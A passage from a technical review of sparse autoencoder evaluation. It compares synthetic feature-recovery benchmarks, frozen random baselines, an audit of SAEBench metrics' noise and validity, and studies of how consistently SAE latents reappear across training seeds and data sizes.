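| SAE width | 3,200 | 4,096 |
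| What the score averages over | All true features | The SAE's latents |
| What counts as success | A direction with a cosine above 0.8 | Firing when the matched feature is present |

Features interfere with each other far more in 100 dimensions than in SynthSAEBench. Suppose a latent points exactly along one feature, which has a strength of 1 when present. When that feature is absent, the 20 features that are present still add noise to the latent's value. Random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.1, so the combined noise is about $0.1 \times \sqrt{20}$, or 0.45. If the latent fires whenever its value exceeds 0.5, it will fire wrongly on more than 10% of activations, while most features are present on fewer than 1%. In SynthSAEBench, the typical cosine is about 0.036 and the noise is about 0.21 of a feature's strength, so the same threshold gives false alarms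 on about 1% of activations. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real occurrences.

About half of Korznikov and colleagues' features are rarer than the rarest one in SynthSAEBench. Learning a feature that appears three times in a million activations barely improves an SAE's reconstruction, but missing it lowers the recovery rate as much as missing a common one.

F1 averages over latents, so an SAE can score well without learning most of the features. If each of the 4,096 latents in a SynthSAEBench SAE perfectly matched a different feature, the SAE would have an F1 of 1 but a recovery rate of only 25%. The cosine threshold is also strict. At an L0 of 25, the Matryoshka SAEs in SynthSAEBench had a mean correlation coefficient of 0.79, so an average latent would have just missed the threshold.

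The two results are therefore compatible. SAEs can learn decent detectors for common features while missing most rare ones, and they do much worse when features overlap heavily. Cui, Zhang and colleagues give some theoretical support in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, where they find that standard SAEs generally fail to recover the true features under superposition, except in an extreme case.

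The two studies' rankings of SAE designs are harder to reconcile. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench's data and measured the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent. With $k = 100$, TopK scored 0.83, JumpReLU 0.50, BatchTopK 0.49 and Matryoshka 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka SAEs best at recovering features, though they didn't test TopK. Different widths may explain part of the conflict. If the average covers all 16,384 features, as it usually does for this measure, an SAE with the recommended 4,096 latents could not reach 0.83, so Korznikov and colleagues probably used much wider ones. L0 also differed, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso went no higher than 45. A researcher choosing between TopK and Matryoshka therefore can't assume that either ranking holds at other settings.

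### Three ways to read the frozen baselines

Korznikov and colleagues found that one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. This could mean that ordinary training teaches an SAE very little, and they suggest that SAEs make small adjustments to random directions instead of discovering new ones. But after 10% of training, the cosines between the directions and their starting points clustered near 0.8, and a change of that size can give every latent a large component in a new direction. The fully frozen versions' lower scores also show that training the frozen parts helps.

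Another reading is that the metrics are too weak. This is convincing for description scores, where a soft-frozen SAE came within a few points of a trained one, and for one-latent probing, where using random directions lowered the score by only 3 points. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any labelled concept by chance. The same weakness limits what they can conclude about TopK. They infer that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over to language models, because frozen TopK SAEs also rivalled fully trained ones on real activations. But if the metrics can't establish whether an SAE has found the right features, this result doesn't show that TopK failed to find them.

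Random directions combined with trained parts may also carry real information. A language model gives similar activations to similar words. A random direction with a high threshold selects only the activations furthest along it, and these may all come from the names of sports teams because the model has already grouped those names together. The latent's description is then true, but the information comes from the model, and the SAE did little to find it. A free encoder can also learn useful firing patterns for whatever directions it is given.

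Weak metrics and partly trained baselines together explain most of the results, so there is no need to assume that SAEs learn almost nothing. But the experiments don't show how much SAEs learn, because no baseline removes all the learning while keeping the SAE otherwise realistic.

Korznikov and colleagues consider the objection that SAEs might represent concepts with groups of latents instead of single ones. They answer that when probes used five latents, the best frozen baseline was only 3% to 8% behind the trained SAE. In five of the six settings they report, though, this gap was wider than with one latent, which gives the objection some support. They add that researchers usually label and steer latents one at a time, so a dictionary whose latents only worked in groups would be much less useful.

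### Using controls to compare training methods

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three frozen versions on the same data, run every test on them too, and look separately at the gap between the trained and frozen versions on each metric. This makes small improvements easier to judge. For example, a new design that raises the one-latent probing score from 0.72 to 0.73 gains a third of the difference between learned and random directions. If the frozen version of the new design also improves, the improvement probably comes from something other than better directions, such as a change in how the encoder selects latents.

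Besides the shuffled decoder and SAEs with random weights, Chanin's audit includes a control that should score perfectly, a dictionary copied from the true synthetic features. A metric that fails to rank this dictionary above a trained SAE, and a trained SAE above a random one, is unlikely to identify the better of two training methods.

Controls can also test individual concepts. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* studied a small network that forecasts implied volatility, the size of future price swings that option prices suggest. The usual checks found five families of concepts in the network's SAE. The researchers changed each family's latents and, as a control, randomly chosen latents from the same SAE, then compared the effects on the forecast. Only one family, which describes how an option's strike price compares with the market price, had a clearly larger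 effect than its control, about 4.5 times as large. Probes could read several of the other families from the SAE, including the current market price, but changing their latents affected the forecast no more than changing random ones.

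## How repeatable the scores and the features are

Controls with random weights can show that a metric responds to learning. Comparing two training methods requires a more sensitive metric, because both SAEs will have learned something and may differ only slightly. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines whether SAEBench's metrics can detect such differences. He scored one SAE repeatedly, tracked the scores of others as they trained, and tested the metrics on synthetic data with known features. He has little reason to exaggerate the faults of SAEBench, which he co-wrote. But he also co-wrote SynthSAEBench, the source of the synthetic data, so the audit depends partly on his own assumptions about what realistic features look like.

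The audit covers the automated interpretability score, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR), targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and two versions of k-sparse probing. The newer version uses the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

Running a measurement twice on the same SAE gives slightly different scores, because chance affects steps such as sampling latents and training probes. Chanin used a Google DeepMind SAE with about 65,000 latents, made for Gemma-2-2B, and ran each measurement on it with five seeds. Any spread in a measurement's scores was therefore noise, since the SAE was the same in every run.

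This spread determines how large a gap between two SAEs has to be before it means anything. If each score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two independent scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. With $\sigma$ known, a gap between two equally good SAEs would exceed $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ only 5% of the time. But $\sigma$ is unknown, and its estimate $s$ comes from just five runs and could be too low. The t distribution allows for this by raising the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.776, so the smallest reliable difference is

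$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Metric | Average score | $s$ | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, Disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Probing, original version, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
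| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

In the original one-latent probing test, a gap of less than about 0.035 could easily be noise. For TPP with 50 latents removed, another SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as this one for a single comparison to tell them apart reliably. With 10 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is larger than this SAE's score.

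RAVEL's Disentangle score varies much less between runs than the two scores it averages, Cause and isolation, which had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. Runs with a higher Cause score must therefore have had a lower isolation score. A likely reason is that a more aggressive edit changes the intended attribute more often but also disturbs the others.

Averaging $S$ runs per SAE lowers the threshold to $t\,s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ also shrinks as the number of runs grows. The threshold is then about $2.27s$ for three runs and $1.46s$ for five. For the original one-latent probing test, these are 0.020 and 0.013. The audit's text lists the multipliers as roughly 1.6 and 1.0, which don't match its formula.

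The thresholds are only a rough guide for other SAEs. For TPP with 50 latents removed, $s$ was 0.021 on this SAE but 0.003 on one for Llama-3.1-8B. Each threshold also applies to only one comparison at a time. Seven designs make 21 pairs, so even if all seven were equally good, we would expect about one pair to exceed the threshold by chance.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored 28 checkpoints of each. He expected a good metric to improve as training went on. The description score, the scores on both probing tests and RAVEL's Disentangle score all improved.

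With 50 or more latents removed, SCR and TPP both fell during training for all four SAEs. With 10 removed, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for the two BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. A researcher who relied on SCR would conclude that training was making these SAEs worse.

That conclusion might be partly right. Training minimises reconstruction error under a sparsity limit, and both error and sparsity can improve while the dictionary gets worse in other ways, as happens with feature absorption. The decline is a reason to be suspicious, but it can't show by itself whether the problem is in the metric or the SAE.

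### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually compare small variations on one design. To imitate this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many inner dictionary sizes the program drew at each training step, from one to four. He trained each variant with three seeds on 300 million tokens and scored it at regular checkpoints. For each metric, he then divided the variance into three parts: differences between variants, differences between seeds of the same variant, and fluctuations between checkpoints of one training run. The variants' share is

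$$\frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, Disentangle score | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
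| Probing, original version, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, the variants' share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 20%. Three of them measure reconstruction (squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity), and one is the fraction of latents that ever fire. The other three are RAVEL's Disentangle score and the scores on the 113-dataset probing test with one and with five latents.

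RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful because the simulation treated all scores as independent, although checkpoints from the same training run share that run's random variation. The training seed affected RAVEL scores as much as the variant did, and rankings from different seeds barely agreed, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. For squared error, the three seeds gave identical rankings.

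For the original one-latent probing test, most of the variation in scores came from retraining the same SAE variant with a new seed. The five-run test could not detect this variation because it rescored a single SAE. A gap of 0.04 might therefore reflect a real difference between two SAEs but be only weak evidence of a difference between the methods that produced them.

Agreement between metrics was also higher when the SAEs differed more. The average rank correlation between pairs of metrics was 0.44 on the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but 0.08 on the four similar variants. On those four, the correlation between the one-latent and ten-latent versions of the original probing test was −0.4. With only four SAEs to rank, these correlations are crude. Some disagreement is reasonable because SAEBench's metrics are meant to measure different abilities, but that doesn't explain a negative correlation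 between two versions of the same test.

### Scores compared with known features

A repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin built versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tests for SynthSAEBench and ran them on 35 SAEs (five designs at seven values of L0). He checked whether SAEs with higher scores also matched the true features better, as measured by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). He could not include the automated interpretability score, which needs real text, or RAVEL, which needs a real language model.

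The probing tasks were to detect a certain feature, or a combination of two or three. They included combinations because a human concept such as "the letter L" may correspond to two features in a model, one for the capital and one for the lowercase letter. The rank correlations between probing accuracy and MCC ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 for features common enough for the SAEs to have learned, and from −0.41 to 0.23 for rarer features, which served as a control.

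The probing test was also too easy. With 16 latents, almost every SAE was more than 99% accurate at detecting single features, even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test can identify a poor SAE but is not good at distinguishing between good ones.

The results for SCR and TPP depended on how many latents the test removed:

| Rank correlation with MCC | 10 removed | 100 removed | 500 removed |
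|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features too rare to have a latent | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Even with 10 latents removed, where SCR looks best, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE built from the true features. This may be because the unwanted signal in these tasks comes from only one or two features. A perfect SAE represents it with one or two latents, so removing 10 also destroys unrelated information that the classifier could use. Gender in a real model may involve many more latents, in which case the synthetic test exaggerates the problem. But nobody knows the right number for a real concept, and the table shows that the wrong number can reverse the ranking.

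None of TPP's three settings in the table passed both this test and the training test. With 10 latents removed, the score rose during training but had no relationship with MCC. With 100 or 500 removed, it correlated with MCC but fell during training.

SCR and TPP also gave different results when Chanin changed the synthetic data. With 10 latents removed, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features fired more often, though each figure comes from just five trained SAEs. TPP did better on the modified data than on the original, with correlations of 0.65 to 0.77, although those comparisons included deliberately broken SAEs and a perfect one, which are easier to rank. The evidence that TPP is invalid is therefore weaker than the evidence that it is noisy.

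Chanin concludes that researchers should use neither SCR nor TPP. Dropping them would leave RAVEL as the only one of the six measurements that can detect wrong latent directions. When he shuffled the directions in a real SAE, SCR fell from 0.21 to about 0, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004 and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29, while the probing and description scores did not change.

### More datasets, and the limits of squared error

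Probing on 113 datasets was the most reliable of the six measurements. Chanin credits two design choices. The first is the number of datasets, compared with only five in the original version. Averaging over more independent tasks reduces noise, and going from 5 to 113 would by itself reduce it by a factor of $\sqrt{113/5}$, or about 4.8. The second is the way the test limits the size of the probes' weights, which discourages them from fitting chance patterns. The newer test chooses the strength of this limit for each task by trying several values on held-out parts of the training data, so the result depends less on one arbitrary setting.

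Squared error separates SAEs better still. On the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, the spread between SAEs was about 14 times the fluctuation between checkpoints, compared with 5 to 7 times for 113-dataset probing and 1.8 times for the description score. Every entry of every activation contributes to squared error, and no probe or language model adds noise. Training also minimises squared error, so it changes smoothly.

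Being repeatable doesn't make squared error a valid measure of how well an SAE recovers the true features. The audit doesn't report a correlation between the two, but SynthSAEBench had already found that Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. In the comparison of Matryoshka variants, squared error was lowest with one inner dictionary size and rose with each one added, whatever the seed. The Matryoshka loss is expected to make reconstruction worse. Squared error measures this change very precisely but can't show whether the latents improved in return.

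### What remains of SAEBench's findings

SAEBench's main result was that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight metrics. Removing SCR and TPP from those five leaves absorption, k-sparse probing and RAVEL. The next table shows how this affects the benchmark's conclusions.

| SAEBench finding | Original evidence | Evidence without SCR and TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs have the least absorption | Absorption | Unchanged, but the audit did not cover absorption |
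| Matryoshka SAEs isolate concepts best | SCR, TPP, RAVEL | RAVEL |
| Matryoshka SAEs are best or near best at probing | Original probing test | Probably too small a lead to be reliable |
| Wider SAEs spread concepts over more latents | Absorption, SCR, TPP | Absorption |
| ReLU SAEs do worst | Loss recovered, absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL | Loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL |
| Most newer designs differ mainly in reconstruction | All metrics | Supported, though weak metrics could also hide real differences |

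The case for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker, but some evidence still supports it. They had the highest F1 on SynthSAEBench, a result that does not depend on SCR or TPP. The 30% to 40% lead on SCR that Karvonen and colleagues reported is also larger than the noise from rescoring, and SCR correlated positively with MCC on the main synthetic data when 20 or fewer latents were removed. With 20 latents removed, however, the SCR score fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs and rose slightly for one Matryoshka SAE, so the size of the lead may depend on when training stops.

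The claim that Matryoshka is the only design whose disentanglement improves with width relied on SCR, so it loses most of its support. Only RAVEL now supports the finding that a very high L0 can help separate concepts.

Chanin did not test absorption, because it diagnoses one specific fault, or unlearning, because it requires a chat model. He tracked training on only one language model and two of SAEBench's seven designs, with one seed per SAE. The four-way comparison of Matryoshka variants used three seeds, the minimum for separating the sources of variance. He acknowledges that a metric could pass all his tests and still be biased on a real language model.

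### Retraining with a different seed

If retraining changes an SAE's scores, it presumably changes its latents too. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the latents change in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights. They then paired the latents of two SAEs, much as the MCC pairs latents with features, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

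Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

Latents that appeared in only one SAE tended to have lower description scores, but some scored very high, so a good description doesn't guarantee that a latent will reappear in another SAE. One latent, described as responding to definite articles and other common words in legal language, scored 0.91. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two had an average cosine similarity of only 0.27.

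The overlap was lower in wider SAEs and those with a higher $k$, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher in ReLU and Gated SAEs than in TopK SAEs.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even stronger effect of $k$ on the small model Pythia-70M. They called a latent stable if SAEs trained from two other seeds both contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. After training on a billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable with $k = 64$, 56% with $k = 128$ and only 3% with $k = 256$. Most latents hardly ever fired with $k = 256$, but even of the active ones, only about 16% were stable.

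The researchers could also predict fairly well which latents would reappear, using six simple measurements from a single training run (AUROC 0.87 at $k = 64$). The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction was to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often, the opposite of what they had expected. Matched latents also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, so the matches were not just accidents of crowding.

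### Consistency as a criterion

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* that researchers should routinely report how similar an SAE's dictionary is across training runs. They measure this similarity with the MCC, but compare two trained dictionaries with each other instead of one with the true dictionary. They take the score of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M as evidence that high consistency is achievable.

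This score averages how similar the paired latents are, while the 42% and 30% figures count how many latents match, so the higher number doesn't necessarily mean better repeatability. If 70% of latents matched at a cosine of 0.95 and the rest at 0.45, the average would be 0.80 even though almost a third of the latents had no close counterpart. Song and colleagues also chose each design's settings to maximise this score, and their SAEs had half as many latents as the Pythia-160M SAEs with 42% overlap. Consistency depended heavily on how often a latent fired, with an average cosine of 0.96 for the most common latents and 0.51 for the rarest.

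A consistency score can help in choosing $k$ for a TopK SAE, since reconstruction error keeps falling as $k$ grows and so can't settle the choice. In synthetic tests, Song and colleagues found that consistency and the match with the true features both peaked at an intermediate $k$.

Their theoretical argument gives two conditions that together make an SAE's dictionary unique, apart from the order and scale of the latents. Different combinations of $k$ or fewer latents must always produce different activations, and the SAE must perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations using $k$ latents for each. Real SAEs never reconstruct activations perfectly, so the result shows what could make dictionaries agree but does not guarantee that they will.

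The studies disagree about which SAE designs are most consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK SAEs the most consistent, and standard ReLU SAEs less so, partly because many of the ReLU latents rarely fired. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, as did *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which used many seeds on GPT-2. In that paper, at similar sparsity, 81% of the ReLU SAE's latents reappeared in at least 95% of other runs, compared with 52% for TopK. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89), so choosing a design for its consistency can mean worse reconstruction.

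Consistency doesn't establish validity either. In the earlier example, merging "pig" and "mammal" into one latent lowers the loss whatever the seed, so every training run could make the same mistake. A low consistency score doesn't necessarily mean the features are wrong. When Song and colleagues gave an SAE twice as many latents as there were true features, its dictionary matched the true features at 0.95, but separate runs matched each other at only 0.77. With spare latents, each run could represent the same features differently.

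### Training on more data

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted shared latents the same way Paulo and Belrose did. The table shows the share of latents on Gemma-2-2B that matched the reference.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
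| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Many SAEBench scores approached their final values long before the end of training. For one ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents, loss recovered was 0.993 after 5 million tokens and 0.995 after 500 million. Absorption was often lower in SAEs trained on less data, so more training may make some qualities worse. An SAE trained on far less data can therefore match a fully trained one on most benchmarks, even though the two share few latents.

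SAEs from independent training runs may match less closely than these did. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a seed.

More data doesn't completely remove the differences between seeds. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the share of latents that almost never reappeared levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

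### Whether different dictionaries can be equally useful

One response is that SAEs don't need to find a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE as one practical way to divide up the space of activations, and Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present its latents as one valid approximation among several. Different dictionaries could each leave out some details and still be useful.

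*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* provides the best evidence for this view. The researchers trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs. The unstable latents, about 10% of the total, fired less often than stable ones and mostly detected surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable latents, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower firing rate.

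As a group, the unstable latents occupied a similar part of the activation space in every run, even though their individual directions changed, so they were not simply noise. A synthetic experiment in which 20 of 100 features lay in a shared two-dimensional plane shows how this can happen. SAEs recovered the other 80 features reliably, but latents in the plane reappeared across runs only about 25% of the time. Many pairs of directions can describe the same plane, so each SAE may represent the plane correctly without identifying the features in it.

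This is reassuring for someone who only needs a good reconstruction, or who uses many latents together. It is less helpful for someone claiming that a model has a particular feature, since that claim is about one direction. It also doesn't help a safety researcher whose SAE lacks a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour. Rare latents are the least repeatable, so training with another seed might have produced one.

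The argument also depends on the dictionaries being equally useful, which is hard to test because the metrics do not reliably separate similar SAEs. Chanin found that the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance in the original one-latent probing score, so dictionaries from different seeds were not interchangeable for finding single latents that match labelled concepts. However, the audit reports shares of variance, so the differences may have been small in absolute terms.

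Training several SAEs can also produce a more repeatable dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting SAE. This SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had competitive SAEBench scores. Repeatability also passed a control that description scores had failed. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents reappeared across seeds, although many still had convincing descriptions.
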